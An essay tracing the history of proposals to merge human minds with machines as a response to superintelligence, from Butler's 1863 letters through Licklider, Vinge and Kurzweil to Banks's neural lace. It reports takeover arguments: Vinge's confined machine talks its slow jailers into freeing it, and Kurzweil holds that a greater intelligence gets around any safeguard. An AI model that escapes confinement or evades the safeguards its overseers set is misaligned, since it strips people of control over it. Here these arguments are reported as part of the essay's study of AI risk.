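# Merging with machines as an answer to superintelligence: the idea from Samuel Butler to Neuralink

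## The fear of being surpassed and the first proposals to join the machines, 1863 to 1993

Merging with machines is a proposed answer to the prospect of machines that think better than people do. Its supporters would join human minds and machine intelligence so closely that the two act as one agent. The best-known advocates today are the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. An early form of the idea appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in the 1860s.

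The proposal responds to a worry about superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Humans run the planet mostly because they out-think the other animals, and it is far from obvious that they would keep running it once something out-thought them. If such machines are possible, people have roughly four options: refuse to build them, build them and try to make them safe, accept a lower place and hope for decent treatment, or join them. People can combine these options, but merger gets much of its appeal from the belief that the other three will fail, so much of the case for it depends on whether that belief is right.

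Intelligence amplification is the use of machines to raise human intelligence, rather than to build separate thinking machines. A pocket calculator is a mild form of it, and merging with machines is the extreme form. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that carries signals directly between a brain and a computer. Most of the recent proposals for merging rely on a BCI, but the earliest did not.

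### Butler's machines, as successors and as limbs

The English writer Samuel Butler sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep and read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch *Press* published his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The letter and its 1865 sequel appear in his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He treated the lever as the ancestor of all machines and compared it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He argued that machines had developed far faster than plants or animals ever had. In his account, people played the role of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that served them. They were also making machines increasingly self-regulating, and he expected self-regulation to become for machines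 what intellect had been for people. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Humans would then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, a comparison similar to Musk's later remark about house cats. Butler made this sound fairly comfortable. People treat their animals well because they need them, and machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and, above all, make more of them. But this reason for kindness would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, as Butler more or less said. He added that machinery was already making machinery.

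Butler ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved our servitude had already begun. The argument is weak, because people cannot do without farming either, and that does not mean their crops have enslaved them. It is also hard to know how seriously to take the letter. Tim Taylor notes in *Babbage Meets Darwin* that commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

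Two years later Butler argued the other side. By then he was back in England, and he sent the *Press* an article called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-work"), which it published on 29 July 1865. The article opens with a glass of hot whisky and water, but Butler told a friend, in a letter reproduced in his published note-books, that he had weighed almost every sentence and had written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

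Butler now argued that people differ from other animals because they can add to their own bodies. Chance and selection had shaped animals' limbs over millions of years, with no choice on the animals' part. Then an ape learned to carry a stick, which helped it to stand upright and later served as a weapon and a lever. It could now add limbs by its own forethought, and it became "a vertebrate machinate mammal", a backboned animal with machinery. The mind grew along with the body, because a creature that handles more things notices more things. Butler thought bees had stayed much the same for centuries because they lack good hands. In his account, a modern man's pocket-book holds his memory, his umbrella is an organ he puts up when it rains, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can share.

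This was a direct reply to the letter of 1863, though Butler did not reveal that he had written that letter himself. He said it was a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper" in treating machines as creatures and expecting them to triumph over mankind. But he contradicted Cellarius more than he refuted him. The earlier argument relied on machines that regulate themselves, while the new examples were umbrellas, watches, false teeth and carriages. A machine is like a limb only while the person using it makes the decisions, and Butler did not discuss whether the comparison still holds when the machine starts making them.

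The rest of Butler's article is about money. If machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor. A rich man can go from New Zealand to England whenever he likes and a poor man cannot, so Butler declared that rich and poor differ in physical organisation far more than the races of mankind do. He called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. He proposed to measure people by their horse-power, conceded that a thousand-horse man is no better than a one-horse man, only more highly organised, and broke off there. The argument is a joke, but it raises a real objection to joining the machines, which is that the people who can pay will join first.

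In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), Butler recalled that he had believed more in the view of machines as limbs but had found the view of them as successors more amusing. (His memory was shaky. He had lost his copy of the second piece, and he placed it a few days or weeks after the first.) He gave the successor view most of the space in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the chapters called *The Machines*, an Erewhonian author urges his country to scrap three hundred years of mechanical progress and shows only contempt for those who would settle for life as well-kept animals. An opponent argues that machines are limbs, but he loses, and the country destroys its machinery. Butler confirms in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* that this opponent's case grew out of the second newspaper piece. The novel thus already contained three of the four options, all except making the machines safe.

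The opponent in the novel has his own fear, that machines might make people so equal in power that the weak would survive and have children, until the human body withered and left nothing but "soul and mechanism". Within a page, he also raises a concern about inequality, saying that only millionaires have the full set of limbs.

Alan Turing pointed to *Erewhon* when he wrote that machines would at some stage take control. A critic in *Sci Phi Journal* traces to it the "Butlerian Jihad", the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Turing took up the book's fear of machines and Herbert, if the critic is right, its ban on them, but neither took up its idea that machines are human limbs. That idea did reach transhumanists, who think humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Fineman (1999) posted the chapter, as *The Book of the Machines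 (Butler)*, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. The post is evidence that the argument was available to them, but not that any of them got the idea of merging from it.

### Licklider's partnership

Butler had described machines as limbs without minds, but the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted a machine that would do part of the thinking. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food, and the tree depends on the insect to reproduce. He contrasted this with what the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", a person with tools, where the person is the only organism and everything else is there to help him. This is the same idea as Butler's machinate mammal, though Licklider did not cite Butler. He also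 contrasted it with systems in which automation has replaced most of the people and the remaining operators do whatever the engineers could not automate.

Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partner came from watching himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did during the hours he counted as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. At one point he had to compare six experimental measurements of how well listeners understand speech against noise, and no two of the experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He needed several hours to put the numbers into comparable form and then a few seconds to see the answer. Licklider admitted that one man keeping notes on himself was an inadequate sample, but people who have worked with data will recognize the problem.

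Licklider therefore divided the labour between people and computers. People would set the goals, supply the motivation, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events, for which computers of that time had no routine. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. They could also make elementary evaluations of a course of action where the statistics allowed it, and would play a secondary part in diagnosis and pattern recognition. Licklider thought people and computers complemented each other because they were so different. He described people as flexible but "noisy, narrow-band devices", and computers as fast, accurate and single-minded.

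He hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", but he did not propose implants. He asked for computers that many users could share, better memory, a desk surface on which a person and a machine could both draw, large wall displays, and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the brain at most of what people regard as their own work, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five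 years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

The founding text on human-computer partnership treats the partnership as a temporary stage, and Licklider did not discuss what would follow it. He wanted better science and faster military decisions, not protection from superintelligence. But his reasoning raises a problem for anyone who does want that protection. The partnership is useful because each side does something the other cannot. If the machine keeps improving and the person does not, the person's contribution shrinks until the machine works just as well alone, so a lasting merger has to improve the person too.

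### Vinge's second road to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up exactly that possibility. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He called the event the Singularity, because our existing models of the future stop working there. (Kurzweil later attached the word to a date, 2045.)

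The argument's central idea came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge did not think it would be. He argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

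He then argued that the alternatives to joining the machines would fail. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever bans it ensures that someone else gets it first. His fictional example of a ban came from *Dune*, the closest he came to mentioning Butler. He compared a locked-up machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Given years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Rules built into the machine's mind would make it less able if they were strict enough to be safe, and competition would favour the version without them.

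These three arguments are brief, and two of them depend on competition. The case would be much weaker if governments could enforce a ban across borders, or if safe machines were about as capable as unsafe ones. Vinge treated both possibilities as hopeless without much discussion.

Accepting a lower place looked worse to Vinge than it had to Butler. Humans might go extinct, but perhaps a scarier possibility was that minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. Vinge recalled Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He thought it a wonderful idea but reported that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what the superior gains, whereas Butler's machines had needed people to stoke them.

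That left intelligence amplification (IA), which Vinge saw as another route to superhuman intelligence. He took it seriously mainly because it was already happening, mostly unnoticed, and was probably easier than AI. A person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on a working mind should take less work than figuring out what a mind is and then making one from scratch. Vinge wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI research, which he did not want to cut. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it.

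Vinge's list also included direct links to the brain. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and because people learn so flexibly, the surgeon might not need to target precisely chosen neurons. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but that would take detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of electrodes, placed with great precision. Adding a fast channel on top of the brain's existing ones would be harder still, and Vinge was certain that just inserting a grid of receivers into a brain would not work. He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming, starting with animal embryos.

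Vinge had hoped that all this would turn up a safer way through the Singularity, since IA at least lets humans take part, but by his own account it did not. He would say only that the proposals deserved consideration and "may give us more options". One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", a serious version of Butler's joke about the thousand-horse man. Vinge (1993) made the point himself in *Technological Singularity*, the slightly revised text for *Whole Earth Review*.

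Vinge's other worry was that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. A machine built from scratch need not have that history, and might turn out kinder than an amplified creature descended from "fang and talon". He saw no guarantee that a superintelligence with a human inside it would be safer than one without, which the usual case for merger assumes.

Vinge's argument from competition also counts against IA, although he did not say so. If rivals will always choose the more capable machine over the safer one, they will also choose a machine alone over a human-machine pair as soon as the human slows it down. IA would then help only if it arrived first, and only for as long as the human part improved the pair's performance. Vinge's claim that IA is the easier route supports the first condition, but he offered no comparable argument for the second.

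The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and treat the unaltered kindly, but even then he questioned whether they would remain the same people. A mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, he argued, or after a few thousand years it starts to look like a repeating tape. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the person it used to be, once it had grown enough. He also expected superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and combine pieces of themselves, so that the self would no longer have a fixed size. He did not regard this as a reason to refuse to merge. He thought the new era would be too strange for ordinary notions of good and evil, which assume separate minds with slow connections between them. Twelve years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he still listed intelligence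 amplification among the possible paths to the Singularity and asked how to make the bad versions less likely.

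## Ray Kurzweil and the transhumanist case for merging

Vinge had listed direct links between brains and computers among several projects worth trying. Eight years later the physicist Stephen Hawking called for such links as a defence against computers, and Ray Kurzweil answered that he had been recommending them all along.

Hawking told the German magazine *Focus* that computers might develop intelligence and take over the world. The Associated Press reported on 1 September 2001, in *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I*, that he wanted people to keep up through genetic engineering. He also wanted a direct connection between brain and computer, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

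In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that machines were gaining fast but dismissed genetic engineering as a way to keep up. He called redesigning people before birth "absurdly slow", because machines would pass human level before the first engineered children grew up. Gene therapy for adults would not help much either, since he thought any brain built from DNA would stay slow and small next to an AI. Elon Musk later made a similar complaint about genetics. Kurzweil considered a link between brains and computers desirable and inevitable, and said he had recommended it "for years". He wanted the connection made by nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell that would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with neurons all over it.

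Hawking and Kurzweil disagreed less than this suggests. Nine days later, Amara Angelica of Kurzweil's website reported that the press had garbled Hawking's remarks by translating them from English to German and back, and she printed his original words in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be slow, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, but that the brain link was urgent. Kurzweil said this was "more in line with my thinking". Hawking gave almost the same answer to the *Daily Telegraph* in October, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), so he evidently meant it. Nothing in the exchange shows that he got the idea from Kurzweil. They still differed about the danger, since Kurzweil did not think that human-level AI was a fate to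 avoid.

The Extropians, the transhumanists who had circulated Butler's chapter two years earlier, also discussed Hawking's remarks. One member, posting as Zero Powers, took Hawking to be proposing a symbiosis and thought people would at some point have to "cross over and abandon the bio-brain, or get seriously left behind". In *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, J. R. Molloy (2001) answered by pasting in Kurzweil's reply. Two messages are too few to show what the movement as a whole thought, but they show that Kurzweil's version reached it within days.

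### The argument from doubling

Kurzweil gave the full case in 2005, in *The Singularity Is Near*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The power of information technology doubles about every year.
2. Computers will therefore match the brain's processing power, and better brain scans will show how the brain uses it. Machines will reach human level by the end of the 2020s.
3. Such machines will soon be far ahead of people, because they will combine human skills with a computer's speed, memory and ability to share what it has learned.
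4. Biological intelligence has a fixed capacity.
5. Nanobots in the brain's capillaries will connect neurons to computers. Each person's mind will then have one part that keeps doubling and one that does not, and in the 2030s the nonbiological part will predominate.
6. Machine intelligence will redesign itself faster and faster, until people without enhancements cannot follow. Kurzweil calls this the Singularity and dates it to 2045.

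Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on its first step. In *The Six Epochs*, the book's opening chapter, Kurzweil (2005) argued that people misjudge the future because they extend the recent past in a straight line. His example was the Human Genome Project. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, so many of them thought the idea of finishing in fifteen years was absurd. But a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. Kurzweil did not claim to know which companies or designs would succeed. He compared technology to a gas, in which no one can predict the path of a single molecule but the gas as a whole behaves quite regularly.

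In *Questions and Answers*, a page written to accompany the book, Kurzweil estimated that matching the whole brain takes about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second, and he expected that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. Ten more doublings by 2030 would then make $1,000 of computing about a thousand times as powerful as a brain. He predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

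These figures mostly measure hardware, and doubling a computer's speed does not double its intelligence. Kurzweil granted that intelligence requires more than computing capacity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he also estimated that programmers' productivity doubles only about every six years, although he argued that better algorithms and models of the brain would supply the software.

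The fifth step matters most for merging, and it has the least support. Kurzweil pointed out that electronics could already exchange signals with neurons, and that some patients had brain implants whose software they could update from outside the body. This is good evidence that implants can work, but much weaker evidence that billions of robots could lodge in the capillaries, work there safely and make a person more intelligent.

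### What has changed since 2005

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He now says that in the 2030s the link will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to "virtual neurons in the cloud". AI would then extend people rather than compete with them, and by 2045 it would expand their minds many millions of times.

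The doubling has slowed, though, and Kurzweil now puts it at about every sixteen months. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Eighteen years of yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000. He nonetheless concludes that the world has "kept on schedule".

Kurzweil's schedule has slipped more for the brain than for AI. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and he wrote of people having software running in their brains by then. In 2024 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. He had also expected working models of the entire brain by the mid-2020s. Sam Kean, reviewing the new book in *We Are the Borg* for The American Scholar, notes that Kurzweil admits to having only a vague idea of how human thinking works. Developers built systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini without that knowledge. Kurzweil's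 date for human-level AI, which critics once thought far too early, now looks reasonable or even late, but the means of merging with it are behind schedule, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to merge to avoid being left behind.

Kean also thinks "noninvasive" is a strange word for sending billions of robots through the bloodstream to the brain. He wonders, too, whether a brain could make any sense of a computer that works so differently. Kurzweil himself describes the workings of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as quite alien to human thought. Vinge's remark that brains learn flexibly only partly answers this doubt, because learning to use a signal falls far short of thinking with it.

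Kurzweil's use of the term "Singularity" has changed slightly. On the question-and-answer page, the merger was "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when progress became too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In 2024 he used the word for the merger itself, in which people join with AI and multiply their intelligence.

His forecasts have not changed since then. In an interview with the podcaster Peter Diamandis, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he stood by 2029 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Musk had said 2026, and Kurzweil replied that people would not be convinced that soon. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a Silicon Valley company that wants to connect brains to computers with nanoparticles taken in through the nose. According to Fortune's *AI visionary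 Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), he said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. This method would avoid surgery, as he had wanted in 2001, though nanoparticles are far simpler than programmable robots.

### How much of the mind stays human

Suppose the biological and machine parts of a merged mind start out the same size, and the machine part doubles every year while the biological part stays the same. After n years the machine part is 2^n times as large as the biological part, so the biological share of the whole is 1/(1 + 2^n). The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast by Kurzweil.

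| Years after the start | Machine part (biological part = 1) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 17 | 131,072 | under 0.001% |

A slower doubling only postpones the result. At sixteen months per doubling, the last row arrives after almost 23 years instead of 17.

Kurzweil conceded the point in his reply to Hawking. He wrote that even with nanobots, people would keep pace with AI only for "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had pointed out that a hybrid brain would end up "99.999…% nonbiological". Kurzweil wrote that the biological portion "becomes pretty trivial", which is the case in the last row of the table.

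Merging can stop working even though the machine half of a merged mind could improve as fast as any other machine. If the machine half has to wait for the neurons, the merged mind has the same handicap as Vinge's teams of humans and computers, which lose to a machine alone once the human slows them down. If it does not wait, the merged mind keeps up, but the neurons contribute almost nothing, and it is unclear how much of the mind is a person.

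Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the biological part could control the merged mind even with a tiny share of its capacity, just as the directors of a large company are a tiny share of its staff and still decide what it does. This is a fair point that the calculation does not refute. But directors need to understand what their staff tell them, and a biological part that thinks millions of times more slowly than the machine part would struggle to understand what it reports. The merged mind would therefore be safe for people only if the machine part kept human values without much supervision.

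Moravec was fairly relaxed about the outcome. In *Robot* (1999), which Kurzweil quotes, he called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs" and "children of our minds". This resembles Butler's idea of machines as successors, except that Moravec expected the heirs to share human goals and values.

### Evolution first, defence second

Kurzweil can concede so much because he sees merging mainly as "the next step in evolution" rather than as protection. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, in each of which information takes a new form: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally the spread of intelligence through the universe. He counts the machines as human even if they are not biological, because humans will have designed them, so on his view a mind that is 99.999% machine is a success.

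Kurzweil opens *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with a long list of the principles behind the Singularity, which includes reversing ageing, cleaning up pollution and producing virtual reality inside the nervous system. Nowhere in the list does he present merging as a defence against hostile machines. Unlike Hawking, who wanted the brain link because he feared AI, Kurzweil would want it even if AI were perfectly safe.

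In the book, people who refuse to merge are represented by Molly, a woman from 2004 who argues with George, a machine intelligence from 2048. When George promises her devotion and even reverence, Molly replies that she would then be his revered pet, which is not what she had in mind. Kurzweil, also a character in the scene, compares preserving her to preserving the rain forest, and she remarks that there is still a little of it left. His best answer is that keeping her would take few resources, because the whole biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. This explains why the machines could easily look after people but not why they would choose to, whereas Butler's machines looked after people because they needed them.

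### The strategy against unfriendly AI

Kurzweil takes misaligned AI seriously. He calls it "unfriendly" AI, and a year after the book he described it as the "most daunting challenge" (Kurzweil 2006). He wrote that nanobots might protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent technology might protect them from rogue nanobots, but that people could do little about a system more intelligent than they are and intent on destroying them. On the question-and-answer page, he says that protection from a pathological AI would have to come from a still more intelligent one. When his imaginary interviewer asks what happens if that one is unfriendly too, Kurzweil refers him to chapter 8.

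Kurzweil begins his answer in that chapter by saying that there is "no absolute protection against strong AI", his term for AI at human level or above. He proposes keeping an open free-market system in which technology advances in small steps and each step has to win acceptance from buyers. He believes this gives technology the best chance of embodying widely held human values, and that secret government programmes would make matters worse. He says AI developed this way will be inside people's bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

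Kurzweil also proposes fostering "our values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity" in society now, to make future machines more likely to share them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds. He thinks no purely technical strategy can work, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures that a lesser one has devised.

Here merging becomes a defence against a hostile AI. It is supposed to work by ensuring that the AI is never a separate party, rather than by making people strong enough to fight it.

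Kurzweil's own dates are a problem for this argument. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the link to the neocortex in the 2030s, so for some years machines as capable as people would exist without being connected to anyone's brain. The argument that "it will be us" does not apply to those machines. They would have to be safe for some other reason, and if people knew how to make them safe, there would be less need to merge with them.

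Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, objected more briefly by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to get the technology first, and he feared a society in which people differed in intelligence more than people and their pets do now. He noted that nuclear weapons are also built and controlled by "us", and no one wants an open market in those. He also denied that greater intelligence must defeat every safeguard, since designers could try to build a machine whose goals do not include defeating them. This last point seems right, because Kurzweil's argument applies to external restraints on a machine, not to the machine's own goals.

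Kurzweil's answer to concerns about inequality was that the price of information technology falls by half each year, and that the rich buy each new device when it is expensive and works badly. In 2005 he put the lag between the first buyers and everyone else at about ten years and expected it to shrink to two or three years by the mid-2020s. That lag would be fine for phones, but if the machine part of a mind doubles in power every year, someone three years behind has an eighth of the power for as long as the lag lasts.

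### Whether the enhanced person is still you

The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether people would survive merging with machines. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she argues that after enough changes the person who remains may not be you, in which case you would have died without anyone noticing, including you.

Whether she is right depends on what a person is. If you are your brain, replacing it ends you. Kurzweil leans towards what Schneider calls patternism, the view that you are the pattern of your mind, as software is a pattern that can run on different computers. He notes that the body replaces its matter all the time, and compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream", which lasts while the water changes.

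Schneider's main argument against patternism comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who is dying, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake finds that he is still in the scanner and still dying. The android has his pattern, so patternism implies that it is Jake. But the man in the scanner has the pattern too, and two beings cannot both be the same person. A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. That would identify the man in the scanner as Jake, but it would also mean that uploading, the copying of a mind from a brain into a computer, does not transfer the person.

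One reply is that nanobots would change a person gradually. Kurzweil expected the Singularity to arrive through "a great many small steps", though he was explaining why the public would accept it rather than answering a puzzle about identity. Gradual change does satisfy the requirement for a continuous path. There would never be two of you, so the story of Jake is a much better objection to uploading than to slow enhancement.

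The comparison with a stream does not settle whether a merged person would still be the same person, because it shows only that a pattern can survive a change of material. Kurzweil's merger also changes the pattern and makes it millions of times larger. He could reply that a child grows into a very different adult and is still the same person. That may be true, but the adult's brain is not 99.999% added machinery. Vinge had the same worry about minds that live for thousands of years. On Kurzweil's schedule, the problem would arise within a couple of decades.

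### Merging as a safety measure

If the aim is to protect humanity, it may not matter much whether the enhanced people are the same individuals as before. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argue in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that a population of uploaded minds working to guard against dangerous AI would be useful even if none of them was conscious or identical to the original person. Consciousness and identity would still matter to someone who merged in order to survive.

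Their survey reviews the main proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. They list merging among the most promising approaches for the medium term, alongside regulating research, confining an AGI, building one that only answers questions, and giving an AGI motivational weaknesses. They leave merging off their list for the long term, where they prefer machines that learn human values and machines with human-like designs.

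The argument for merging is that more capable machines would not be a problem if people could improve themselves to the same level. Sotala and Yampolskiy think uploading is the most promising way to do this, because it avoids the difficulties of altering a living brain. Researchers could record everything an uploaded brain does, change any part of it without surgery and run it on faster hardware. If a mind were still partly biological, the biological part would slow it down. So they rate full uploading, Kurzweil's final stage, above the nanobots meant to lead up to it.

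They are less sure that the result would still have human values. An extension built on the same principles as the brain, and joined to it gradually, might leave a person roughly human, but a link to very different software might not. Competition could also erode those values, because employers might copy the uploads who work hardest and mind deletion least, until most of the population was like that. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people might hand over one skill after another to unconscious modules, until they no longer experienced anything.

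Sotala and Yampolskiy also have doubts about timing, because research on uploading might produce AGI first. Engineers may find it easier to build a mind from basic principles than to copy one. They borrow a comparison from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said it is easier to build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. They add that the opposite can also be true, since someone who knows nothing about architecture would do better to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Moravec himself expected uploading to come after AGI. He thought uploads would be weaker than minds native to computers unless they became something radically non-human.

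Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that AGIs would eventually outperform uploads in every field, even if uploads came first. But a trustworthy team of uploaded researchers, thinking much faster than ordinary people, might work out how to build a safe AGI before anyone else built a dangerous one, although such a team would hold tremendous power.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are less persuaded by Kurzweil's plan to foster good values in society. They argue that a machine can understand human values without sharing them, just as people understand opinions they reject. Society would therefore need some way to restrain the machines that did not share them, and eventually only other machines could do that. Those machines would already have to be safe, so Sotala and Yampolskiy would rather work directly on making AGI safe.

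## Iain M. Banks's neural lace: what it does in the novels and how the name reached Silicon Valley

Sotala and Yampolskiy would rather make machines safe than merge with them. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society that has, in a sense, done both. Superintelligent machines run it and treat its people kindly, and nearly everyone has a neural lace, a computer that grows through the brain. In 2016 Elon Musk used the same name for the implant he thought people would need to keep up with AI, but Banks's novels don't really present merging as protection from AI.

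Banks called his society the Culture. In *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman counts ten books about it, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks described a loose federation of seven or eight humanoid species, about nine thousand years old, with some thirty trillion citizens. They have no money or laws, and nobody needs a job, because machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery. Most people live on artificial rings millions of kilometres across, and many others live on enormous starships. A superintelligence called a Mind controls each starship and many of the rings. The Culture also has drones, robots about as intelligent as a person.

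### What the lace does

A lace grows from a seed into a mesh of fine wires throughout the brain. According to Fandom's *Neural lace*, a fan encyclopedia entry with chapter references, a full lace adds less than half a per cent to the brain's bulk. People use it to talk silently to each other and to machines, to look things up, and to operate machinery as if it were part of their body. It also improves memory. Over many years, some laces build up a record of the whole mind, which the Culture can use to restore a person who has died.

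*Excession* (1996) is mostly about how the Minds respond to a mysterious black sphere at the edge of Culture space, but it also shows how ordinary the lace is. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) quotes a line about the young agent Ulver Seich, whose body is entirely unmodified "apart from the neural lace of course, but that didn't count". Another character gives up his lace for a month because the theme of that year's festival is Primitivism. He rather enjoys not knowing exactly what time it is or where he is, but he has to remember people's names himself, and he had forgotten how bad unaided memory is.

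Later, aboard a ship with a collection of torture instruments, Seich picks up a slippery blue mesh and asks the ship, through her own lace, what it is. The ship tells her that it is a neural lace, and that nobody has yet invented a more refined or economical way to torture creatures like her. She had never thought of it that way, but a device that can put any signal into a brain can also put pain there. Fandom also notes that an enemy might be able to corrupt a lace and control its wearer.

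In *Surface Detail* (2010), Lededje Y'breq has belonged since birth to Joiler Veppers, the richest man in her society, as payment for her father's debt. She runs away and he murders her. But as Strange Horizons explains, a visiting Culture ship had given her a lace several years earlier without her knowledge, and it captured her personality. She wakes up in a new body as a free member of the Culture, which Gizmodo attributes to a ship's whim.

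Susan Schneider's doubts about copied minds apply here too. Only one Lededje is left, so nobody has to choose between two of her as they would with Jake in *Mindscan*, but the original may still have died and a very good copy woken up. Either way, the lace protected her from a human being, and a Mind decided to give it to her without her agreement.

### Whether the lace protects anyone from the Minds

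The lace does not bring people anywhere near the level of a Mind, which suggests that Banks did not mean it as a defence against AI. Fetlińska, borrowing from Nick Bostrom, gives two reasons for the gap. A brain cannot grow beyond the skull, while a machine can be as large as a warehouse or, in the Culture, a planet. Neurons are also much slower than transistors. A month feels like a series of life sentences to a drone in *Excession*, and drones are slow by the standards of Minds, which spend their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws.

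In the chapters of *Surface Detail* that Fandom cites, however, a lace and drugs from altered glands together speed up a person's awareness to nearly the level of an AI. This speed doesn't make the person think like a Mind, and even the overwhelming displays a lace can show its wearer have only a fraction of the depth a Mind normally experiences.

The humans do not govern through their laces either. In theory everyone governs, because any citizen can call a referendum on anything, and each human or machine has one vote. But a supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the results, and the humans involved are mostly liaison officers. Citizens have less say aboard ships. Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova. In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), he spoke of Minds "running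 the really complicated stuff".

The people of the Culture are safe because of the Minds' character. Other AIs design the Minds to want to live, experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thinking. Banks thought it quite possible that such machines would agree to help the civilisation that made them. Anyone building a mind greater than their own would be foolish to build one that hated them, according to a passage in *Look to Windward* (2000) that Fetlińska cites. In that novel, Culture AIs inherit something of their makers' character. Some civilisations tried to build "perfect" AIs without this inheritance, and those machines almost immediately left the material universe.

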